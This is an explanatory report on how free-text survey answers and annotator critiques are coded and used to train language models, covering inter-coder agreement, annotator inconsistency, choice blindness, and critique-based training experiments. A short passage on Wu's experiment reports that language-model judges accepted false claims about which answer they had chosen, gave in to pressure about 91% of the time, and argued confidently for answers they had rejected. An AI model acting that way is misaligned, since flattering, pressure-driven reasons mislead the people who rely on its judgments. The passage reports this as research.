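Long answers can be harder to code than short ones. At ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data*, Frederick Conrad presented work with Mick Couper on 32,362 descriptions of people's occupations, each classified by two coders. They expected coders to agree more on longer descriptions, but the coders agreed less. Critiques are much longer than a typical description of an occupation, averaging about 73 words in HelpSteer3. Splitting critiques into separate points might help, if coders can agree where to split them.

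### How ANES scored answers about William Rehnquist

Coders can follow a rule consistently and still get misleading results if the rule is poor. ANES used to ask Americans what job William Rehnquist held. He was Chief Justice of the United States, and ANES scored "a Supreme Court justice" as incorrect. In 2000, the official codes counted only about one in ten respondents as correct, although roughly another quarter had given nearly correct answers.

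The scores influenced a debate about whether the public's preferences should matter in confirming justices. Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court?*, note that commentators who doubted this had cited the public's supposed ignorance. Gibson and Caldeira ran two national surveys with closed questions and found far higher levels of knowledge. Part of the difference arises because it is easier to recognise a correct answer in a list than to recall it, but the scoring rule by itself classed many partly informed people as ignorant.

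A high kappa would not have exposed this problem. Two coders who check whether a reply contains the word "chief" will rarely disagree, and both will reject "Supreme Court judge". ANES often did not even measure agreement between coders. DeBell (2013), in *Harder Than It Looks*, concluded that ANES had coded political knowledge for two decades by procedures that were "neither reliable nor replicable". ANES acknowledges that before 2008 one person typically did the coding, and that perhaps nobody ever calculated its reliability. DeBell's remedies included specific rules with a stated rationale, credit for partly correct answers, and several coders working independently.

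ANES found other faults in its old codebooks. Coders had nearly 600 codes for what people liked and disliked about the presidential candidates, but in 1996 they never used 42% of them, and the 30 most common codes covered more than half of the answers. Some definitions also changed between elections. A category that covered poor people, needy people and the unemployed in 1996 covered poor, needy, handicapped and disabled people in 2000, so an apparent change in voters' concerns could have come from the codebook. Similarly, a developer who redefines "factual error" halfway through a project would struggle to tell whether the policy had become more accurate.

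### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models for it. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, tested three models from 2024 on 5,072 German answers about why people took part in a survey panel. The codebook had 22 categories, such as payment, interest in the topics and helping science. Two survey researchers had coded the answers independently, agreeing with a kappa of 0.91, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements. The table shows each model's kappa with the resulting human codes.

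| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Names and definitions | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Names and one example each | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Further training on human codes | 0.94 | – | – |

Each model coded the answers twice. Mistral NeMo gave exactly the same codes both times, but when it was given only the category names, its codes often differed from the human codes (kappa = 0.53).

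The best result came from training GPT-4o on 4,048 of the human-coded answers and testing it on the other 1,024. That is a lot of hand coding for a method meant to replace it, but it could be worthwhile here because the panel had collected about 25,000 answers. The kappa of 0.94 partly reflects success on common categories. The trained model's macro F1 score, which gives every category equal weight, was 0.87 out of 1.

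GPT-4o had particular trouble with answers that didn't fit the codebook. Human coders had put 255 answers in a category for "other" or unidentifiable reasons. Working from category names alone, GPT-4o put only five of them there. It assigned 40 to "help society", 36 to "tell opinion" and most of the rest to other specific reasons. It had been prompted to make its best guess even in hard cases, which probably contributed. After further training, it correctly identified 34 of the 51 such answers in the test set.

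The same mistake would be damaging with critiques, because one reason to collect free text is to learn about complaints nobody anticipated, and a coder that forces those complaints into existing categories would hide them. A developer could reduce this risk by telling the model that "none of these" is an acceptable answer and having a person read every critique it labels that way, along with a sample of the rest.

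#### Comparing categories that coders invent

Sometimes coders have no codebook and create categories as they read. Two coders may then use different names for the same group of answers, so kappa no longer applies. The adjusted Rand index compares the groupings and ignores the names. To calculate it, researchers look at every possible pair of answers, count the pairs that both coders grouped together or both separated, and correct for chance agreement.

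Suppose one coder files critiques 1, 2 and 3 under "accuracy" and critiques 4, 5 and 6 under "style". The other files 1 and 2 under "facts" and the remaining four under "presentation". Six critiques make 15 pairs. Both coders put four of these pairs together and keep six apart, so they agree on ten. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average. The index is therefore

(10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) ≈ 0.32.

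As with kappa, identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. Moving one of six critiques to a different group lowered the index to 0.32, although small examples exaggerate the effect.

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) used this index to compare GPT-5.4 with five human coders on 903 answers from a survey of PhD students across Europe. The coders first created specific codes, then grouped them into broader themes. Agreement between the model and the humans averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

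Bergmann and colleagues also compared each coder's codes with the same coder's themes, and report figures of 0.68 for the humans and 0.76 for the model. These figures measure how much a coder's grouping changed when codes became themes. Only one person coded each of the six questions, so the study has no measure of agreement between two people and can't establish whether GPT-5.4 agrees with a human coder as well as a second human would.

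Agreement on codes varied widely between questions. The index was 0.35 for how to improve doctoral students' finances and 0.85 for whether respondents had anything else to add. When the human coders saw the model's results, all of them, even the coder of the question on finances, said the results reflected their own categories and that they would support using the method. People may readily accept a plausible set of categories even when it groups the answers quite differently from their own, so their approval is a poor substitute for independent coding.

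#### Three models with one codebook

Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, wrote codebooks after reading students' answers about how they used AI, then had language models do all the coding. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash independently coded 756 answers, and all three gave identical codes to 445 of them (58.9%). A fourth model, Claude Fable 5, settled the rest by applying the codebook rather than by majority vote.

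Agreement on individual codes was much higher. Across the 95 more common codes, the median value of Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more coders, was 0.88. Agreement on whole sets was lower because an answer could receive several codes, and a single difference made the sets unequal. If three models all agreed on each of ten codes 95% of the time, independently, they would agree on the whole set only about 60% of the time. Critiques that make several points would raise the same problem. To count how often annotators mention length, a developer can rely on the agreement for that one code, but the reliability of a complete list of faults in each letter depends on agreement on the whole set.

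Geng and colleagues did not compare the models' codes with human codes. They state that agreement between models shows that the coding is reliable, not that it is valid.

### When coders share an error

Reliability is the consistency of the codes, and validity is how well they capture what people meant. Suppose 30 of 100 critiques report a factual error, but 10 of those do so only indirectly, as in "I'd double-check the legal bit". If two models both miss the indirect reports and code everything else correctly, they mark the same 20 critiques and their kappa is 1, even though they have missed a third of the reports.

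Human coders can share errors too. Conrad and Couper asked coders to describe their thinking and found that they used informal rules that might raise agreement but did not affect accuracy. Similarly, two models might both label any critique containing the word "law" as being about a factual error. Models trained on much of the same text may be especially likely to share such errors, and adding a third or fourth model would not necessarily expose them.

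At the same ANES conference, Patrick Sturgis distinguished random coding errors from correlated ones, which arise when a particular coder tends to misapply a code. If 20 people share the work equally, one person's consistent errors affect about a twentieth of the answers, whereas a single model coding everything affects the whole dataset with its consistent errors. Collecting more critiques reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias that applies to every critique.

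Checking for shared errors requires evidence from outside the group of coders. A developer can have experts code a random sample and compare their codes with the model's. But von der Heyde and colleagues caution that human coders can agree on systematic mistakes, which a model may then copy. Researchers can also use member checking, which means asking the people who wrote the answers whether the coding is right. This is often impractical after a survey, but annotators are still working when their critiques arrive. A form could show "You reported an invented law in letter B" and ask the annotator to confirm or correct it. Checking a random 5% of critiques this way would take little time and would test whether the coding matches what the annotators meant.

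### The coder inside training

Every method that trains a policy on critiques contains a coder, usually a language model, that selects part of a critique's meaning and converts it into something the training algorithm can use. The coder may turn a critique into a revised answer, a checklist or a score, or decide whether two critiques make the same point. Some methods give the critique directly to the policy, but then the policy has to interpret it, and there is no written record of that interpretation to check. A model can learn to imitate critiques word for word without any coding, but something must interpret its critiques before they can improve another model's answers.

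If an annotator writes "This reads like a lawyer wrote it" about a letter to a landlord, the comment may be praise from someone who wants the landlord to take the letter seriously, or a complaint from someone who hopes to stay on good terms. If the coder guesses wrong, the policy will learn the opposite of what the annotator wanted.

Small error rates can also have large effects when a fault is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 critiques report an invented law, and a coder finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It codes 93.5% of the critiques correctly, but 45 of the 125 it flags, or 36%, contain no such report. If another model then removes the supposedly invented law from the letter behind each flagged critique, up to 45 letters could lose a real one, and training on them would teach the policy to leave out legal references that tenants need.

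The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. If the 45 mistakes are unrelated, they mostly weaken what the policy learns from the 80 correct revisions, but if they all concern unfamiliar local laws, the policy may learn to avoid citing local law. The survey studies measured how coding errors distort categories and counts, not how they affect a trained policy, so measuring these effects requires training experiments.

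A preference label doesn't need to be coded because the annotator has already reduced their judgment to a single value. This is an advantage, since a coder has to guess what the annotator meant by a comment like "this reads like a lawyer wrote it." But nobody else sees the rules annotators use to reduce their judgments.

Developers can inspect and change the rules for coding critiques. Researchers could reassess the replies about Rehnquist because ANES had kept people's original words. A developer who stores the original critiques can likewise recode them when a better model becomes available or the codebook turns out to be wrong, but can't recover the reasons behind a label from the label alone.

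## Whether labels and stated reasons reflect what people value

An annotator shown the same two letters twice might choose letter A on Monday and letter B on Thursday. A developer could record both labels accurately and still not know what the annotator values. A written reason might help, but the annotator could have made it up after choosing. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied both problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

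### Opinions that people form when asked

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked almost random. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that responses shift dramatically when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option, which annotation forms that require a choice between A and B don't offer.

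People may also have real concerns but no settled view of how to weigh them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Similarly, an annotator who has just checked some legal facts might choose letter A for its accuracy, then an hour later, after struggling through several long answers, choose letter B because it is shorter.

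A constructed preference still carries some information. If an annotator would pick A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent this as a score gap of about 1.1 in A's favour. A non-attitude carries no information about values, but the label it produces looks the same in the dataset.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored the answers they received in their own conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

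These figures probably overstate how unstable people's judgments are. Both the request and the answer were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, so in the others the annotator may have noticed a real difference between the two answers. The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of requests, and in four of these one request was meant to be more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the annotator had correctly given the more harmful request a much higher score in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

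The other three pairs give a cleaner test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests in each pair meant the same thing. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The PRISM researchers examined 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same request. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

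| Classification | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

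The scores show that these people were inconsistent, but the researchers acknowledge that their explanations are interpretations. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in that category. The person who scored the reply to "Hello" might have given it 100 because it was a perfectly good greeting and 10 because it contained nothing useful. That would make it a constructed preference, and a written comment could have distinguished it from a non-attitude. The 57% describes only the inconsistent cases, not PRISM as a whole.

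#### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers would train on. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in the same number of that annotator's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores were no more alike within a theme than across the whole dataset.

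Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five annotators, dropping the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The appendix reports the changes differently, with 17 requests flipping when the panels used only the more consistent annotators and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones.

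The paper treats a high ratio as a sign of unstable judgment, but some careful annotators would also have one. A theme can contain both mild and severe requests, so someone who scores them 20 and 90 will vary more than someone who scores everything in the theme 95. Dropping annotators with high ratios could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions or are more lenient, much as NVIDIA's agreement filter could remove the one annotator who had checked the law. Retesting people on identical items would avoid this problem.

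#### Objections to the findings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, which persists among annotators who pass attention checks and depends on the content. They found that 24% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to the two reactor requests, while only 5% did so for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Carelessness would probably have affected both pairs. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in who was inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

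Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistics alone, such as a reward model that estimates a separate error rate for each annotator, would not be enough because the different failures need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, and fix the form or instructions if people misunderstand the task. They add that the errors in PluriHarms do not cancel out, because less consistent annotators were also more lenient, though this argument depends on how well the ratio measures consistency.

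Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 project and expose the least reliable annotators. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

The most important objection is that none of this may matter much once a model has trained on enough data. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they don't know how common the problem is elsewhere or how much it affects trained models. They also have not shown that removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves the reward model, which they call an open empirical question.

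### Retesting comparisons between answers

The PRISM and PluriHarms results concern scores for single items, and choosing between two answers may be easier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test. Participants compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so they were judging something they knew about. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

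Participants preferred the same answer both times in 68% of comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been small, such as from "slightly better" to "about the same".

If people made independent errors at the same rate each time, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%. The earlier estimate of 18% assumed that two different annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If the retest figure is typical, much of the disagreement between annotators could come from individual inconsistency rather than differences in values.

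The researchers responded by training only on the "much better" labels. This fits a result in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which trained small reward models on Anthropic's public preference labels after deliberately reversing some of them. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the answers were closest in quality, as judged by a reward model, one of the retrained models changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest differences. Unstable labels may therefore do the most harm when the answers are close in quality, which is also when people are least sure. Developers might not notice, because reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

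Pooling many people's labels does remove some of the instability. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared chatbot answers that contained advertisements placed in different ways. When the researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This supports the view that random errors average out. But everyone used the same form, so if the form influenced people's choices, it would have done so in both halves.

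### How instructions and wording change labels

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such effects with a simple game. Participants learned that a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose the path they preferred from each pair of short paths.

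A person comparing two paths could sensibly pick the one with the higher score so far, or the one that leaves the vehicle able to reach the higher final score. A path that collects a coin but heads away from the destination might be the better choice under only the first rule. The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant score, teaching them the rule, or changing only the question. The table shows how often people's choices followed each rule without and with each intervention.

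| Intervention | Followed "score so far" | Followed "best final score" |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant score | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching the rule | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their choices towards the first rule. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already chose that way. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly increased agreement with a different one.

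Everyone had learned the same points system, so the interventions changed how people expressed their preferences, not what counted as success. People could follow a rule they didn't fully accept. Those taught to choose by the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those taught the other rule. A developer who saw only their choices would have overestimated how much they valued the score so far. A comment such as "A has more points, but it's going the wrong way" would have revealed the conflict.

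Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. Reward models assume that people choose in a particular way, and training people to choose that way usually helped the models recover the correct points system. In terms of Coyne's roles, such training makes sense when annotators are applying the designers' standards, but it is a problem when their labels are supposed to show what the public thinks. The experiments were small, with nine or ten people per group except where the researchers displayed the scores, and they used paths in a game rather than written answers. The results make it plausible that "Which letter is better?" and "Which letter would you send?" would produce different labels, but don't show how different.

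### Reasons that people infer

People may not be able to report accurately why they chose as they did, which would limit how well critiques can clarify ambiguous labels. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known study, as Wu recounts it, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

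Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly have caused their choice, much as an observer would. They are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they go wrong when the real cause is something they didn't notice or wouldn't think relevant, such as the position of an option. Labels can help detect some of these causes when critiques don't mention them. For example, if annotators favour whichever letter is on the left, a developer who randomises the order can detect this from the labels, even though the critiques might mention only tone and clarity.

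*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Someone may report accurately that a pair of stockings felt softer without knowing that its position produced that impression. Likewise, an annotator whose critique calls a letter cold can be right that it felt cold but wrong about why.

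*Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, distinguishes people's motives for avoiding the truth about themselves from limits on their access to their own minds. Paying annotators for honesty might counter those motives without improving that access.

#### When explaining worsens a judgment

Explaining a preference can also change it. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons. In a second experiment, students' choices of university courses agreed less with expert opinion if they analysed their reasons or had to consider how every feature of every course affected them. The latter result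 suggests that a long checklist could have the same effect as an open question.

The usual explanation is that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with their first reaction. This should worry developers most when they want annotators' overall impressions, such as whether a letter sounds sincere. It is less of a concern for factual checks, such as whether a law exists, because thinking harder should bring the annotator closer to the right answer. Expert agreement is an imperfect standard for taste, since a student can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike.

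### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it cannot prove that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by asking people to choose the more attractive face from each of a series of pairs. In a few trials, they covertly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained their choice by describing features of the face they had rejected, which could not have been why they chose the other one.

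Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, people explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had. Interviews afterwards suggested that people had missed the swaps, rather than being too polite to mention them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) connects this work to Nisbett and Wilson's paper, which it describes as hugely cited but without a research programme to continue it.

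Later studies found the same effect for moral and political attitudes, although Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps, more than in the earlier studies. Conversely, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. An annotator who thinks they have clicked the wrong letter could therefore "correct" a label that was right.

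#### A test with people judging AI answers

Wu's experiment comes closest to ordinary annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the comparisons, they saw one answer on a new page, labeled as the one they had chosen, and were asked to justify their choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

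| What the justification contained | Number of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that this was the wrong answer | 18 |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Details from the substituted answer | 42 |
| Only vague praise, such as "Good response" | 71 |

In one case, a person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

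People did not report 91% of the swaps, but they did not always invent reasons for the substituted answer. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on that answer. Of the 111 that gave specific details and did not report the swap, 69 matched the person's real choice rather than the one shown on the page, so a developer who had the text could have spotted the mismatch. These counts depend on how language models coded the justifications, although Wu's procedure included a manual check.

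The design also made swaps hard to notice, because the justification page hid the other answer, and some pairs may have differed only slightly. The experiment shows that some people will defend an answer they rejected as readily as one they chose, so a fluent critique is weak evidence that the annotator had those reasons when choosing. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since developers don't normally swap people's choices.

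Even a vague justification may be informative, because someone who writes "Good response. I like it" may have had no real preference or may have put little effort into choosing. A developer could test this by having annotators judge the same pairs again and checking whether those who gave vague reasons change their choices more often than those who gave specific ones.

#### The same test on AI judges

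Wu also tested 15 language models acting as judges. Each chose between two answers and gave a reason, and then the experimenter calmly thanked it for preferring the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models could still read their earlier reasoning, which made the test easier than the one people took. When Wu had the models first state only their choice, without a reason, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time instead of 1.5%, though six models still detected almost all the false statements.

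Direct pressure worked much better. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Replacing human critics with models still leaves the risk of invented reasons, because some of these models also wrote confident arguments for answers they had just rejected.

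### Faults in the text and motives in the annotator

These findings cast more doubt on what annotators say about their motives than on what they say about the responses. "B cites a law that does not exist" is a claim about the letter that anyone can check. It can be true even if the annotator chose A because it was on the left and noticed the invented law only when asked for a reason. "I chose A because I care about accuracy" is a claim about the annotator's own motives, which Nisbett, Wilson and Johansson found people could misreport.

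A developer can't look up whether a comment such as "B sounds rude" is right, but can ask other annotators whether they agree. People also seem fairly consistent when they judge features of a text. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings stayed stable when the same pairs reappeared in reverse order after a long delay. Similarity is simpler to judge than rudeness, but the result suggests that some judgments about a text can be stable even when preferences are not.

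If a comment is checkable, a developer can discover that it is false, as with the praise for the mistaken answer about Lucifer. A true comment can also mislead if the fault it identifies had little effect on the annotator's choice. Suppose annotators often mention length because it is easy to see, but choose mostly by tone. A developer who used their critiques to set priorities would train the policy to write short letters and neglect their tone.

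A developer could test a stated reason by changing the text, for example by replacing the invented law in letter B with a real one and asking a new group to choose between A and the revised B. If everything else is unchanged and the share choosing B rises from 40% to 70%, the invented law strongly affected people's choices. If the share stays at 40%, annotators were pointing out a real fault that had little effect on which letter they chose. The developer learns what to change from the critique and how much it matters from the new labels. Using a new group avoids the risk that people will stick to a reason because they have already written it down.

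Reasons people think of after choosing can still be worth following. Alignment fidelity depends on what people would endorse and the reasons they would give, not on what caused a particular click. An annotator who picked A for no good reason might still sincerely want models not to invent laws. Developers can test this by asking again later or by checking whether the annotator rejects invented laws in other letters. The choice blindness experiments suggest that asking only once, right after the choice, is unreliable, because people may then endorse almost anything that seems to be their own view.

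Critiques have a clearer advantage when annotators understand "helpful" differently, because repeat tests cannot detect that difference. One annotator might complain that a letter omits the tenant's legal options, while another complains that it ignores how worried the tenant is. The developer can learn how each annotator understands the word from the faults they mention, even if neither has insight into their own mental processes.

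A few critiques may not show whether annotators understand "helpful" differently or disagree about the letter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. An interviewer can ask annotators to apply their definitions to a new letter, which tests their understanding better than asking them to explain an old choice.

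## Experiments that train a model on critiques

An annotator's comment that letter B invents a law will improve the next letter only if a training method turns it into a change in the policy's parameters. Unlike a preference label, the comment can't be put directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. Most methods rely on the fact that a language model can often improve an answer after reading a criticism of it. They train the policy on the improved answer, or on the difference that the criticism made.

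An improvement in the policy doesn't prove that human critiques are better than labels. The critiques may have come from a model that could have done the task itself, or one side of the comparison may have had more data, more paid hours or more computation. The measure of success matters too, because accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't measure alignment fidelity, which depends on whether the people giving feedback would endorse the answers.

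### Revising summaries in response to critiques

In imitation learning from language feedback, a model revises an answer in response to a critique, and the policy then learns to produce the revised version without seeing the critique. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The method has four steps:

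1. An annotator reads a model's summary and describes its most important shortcoming in their own words.
2. A language model receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
3. The same model answers a yes-or-no question about whether each revision incorporates the feedback. The method keeps the revision with the highest probability of "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question.
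4. Developers fine-tune the policy to produce that revision from the post alone.

For letter B, the critique would be "this law does not exist", and the policy would learn to write the letter without the invented law. The third step is a form of coding, because a model decides whether a revision does what the annotator asked.

In 2023, only very large models could revise text usefully in response to written feedback. Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three particular ones and change nothing else. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The rate was 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and less than 2% for the two smallest. Later experiments obtained useful revisions from models with 8 billion parameters.

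For the main experiment, 31 annotators recruited through Surge AI worked on 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator chose between two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary. The critiques averaged about 20 tokens, and 77% of them concerned missing information, compared with 16% for factual accuracy. Data collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000. In a check on ten posts, annotators agreed with each other on 70% of comparisons and with the researchers on 81%. The 70% rate is the same as in the earlier estimate that a label carries at most 0.31 bits.

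#### How much the critiques improved the revisions

Human evaluators compared the revisions with the original summaries. Revisions made with the annotator's critique won 63.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. Much of the improvement didn't depend on the critique, since revisions won 59.4% of the time when the model was only told to improve the summary.

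The critiques had a clearer effect on whether revisions fixed the fault the annotator had named. Evaluators found that 30.8% of revisions fixed it without the critique, 49.6% with it, and 57.4% when the model also chose the best of five revisions. More than two-fifths of the chosen revisions still did not fix the main fault, and the policy learned from revisions like these.

The model was also weak at choosing among revisions. Its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while picking the longest one won 65% of the time. Length may have worked because most critiques complained of missing information. On a task with a word limit, like the landlord letter, picking the longest revision would favor excess length.

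#### Comparing critiques with labels

Scheurer and colleagues compared the critique-trained policy with a label-only method. For the latter, they trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons, had an existing model write 64 summaries of each new post, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They also combined the two methods by having the critique-trained policy write the 64 summaries. Human evaluators then compared the results with human-written summaries.

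| Training method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 36.0% |
| Labels only, best of 64 | 45.1% |
| Critiques and labels, best of 64 | 50.8% |
| Imitating human summaries | 35.4% |

Training on labels alone scored nine points higher than training on critiques alone, and training on both did about as well as the human summaries. People wrote the critiques, supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment is directly relevant to human approval.

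Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The label method could select from 64 summaries of each post, while the policy trained only on critiques generated one. But annotators took 182.5 seconds on average to write a critique and 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, so they could have produced nearly 15,000 labels in the time they spent on 5,000 critiques. More labels would probably have helped the label method, because its reward model's accuracy rose from 67.2% with 1,000 labels to 73.4% with 5,000.

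A fairer estimate of what the critiques added is the 5.7-point difference between the combined method and labels alone, since both used the same reward model to choose from 64 summaries. But some of that difference may come from fine-tuning. In a separate evaluation, the model that wrote the original summaries won 22.5% of comparisons with human summaries. GPT-3 fine-tuned on those original summaries won 27.3%, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions won 31.3%. The revisions added about four points, some of which could have come from revising without a critique. On this evidence, the critiques helped modestly and took three times the effort of labels.

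### Marking the faulty passage

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* applied one critique to a whole summary. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers to questions about a document, and gave their reasons. The model that wrote each answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.

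Each rewrite produces a preference pair in which the newer version should be preferred. If an annotator dislikes letter B's curt greeting and its invented law, the model rewrites the greeting first and then the law, so the first pair differs mainly in the greeting and the second mainly in the law. This largely solves the problem that one choice can have several reasons, because the developer knows in advance why the newer version should be better.

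The annotators mostly ticked reasons from a list, with the option to add free text. CH-Wang and colleagues had built the list from an open pilot with three other annotators, which produced 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for detailed feedback than for free-text critiques in particular.

The extra detail added little time. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds to complete the full task, 9% longer. In the summary experiment, a critique took three times as long as a label. The difference was smaller here probably because annotators spent most of their time reading a document and two long answers, and because ticking a box is quicker than writing a sentence.

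CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on different kinds of pairs. Four people then judged 263 comparisons between the resulting answers, and the researchers used these judgments to calculate an Elo rating for each model. The model trained on 277 ordinary preference pairs scored 1465, while the one trained on 277 of the stepwise rewrites scored 1620, a lead that corresponds to winning about 71% of comparisons. Training on all 1,303 rewrites raised the rating only slightly, to 1634.

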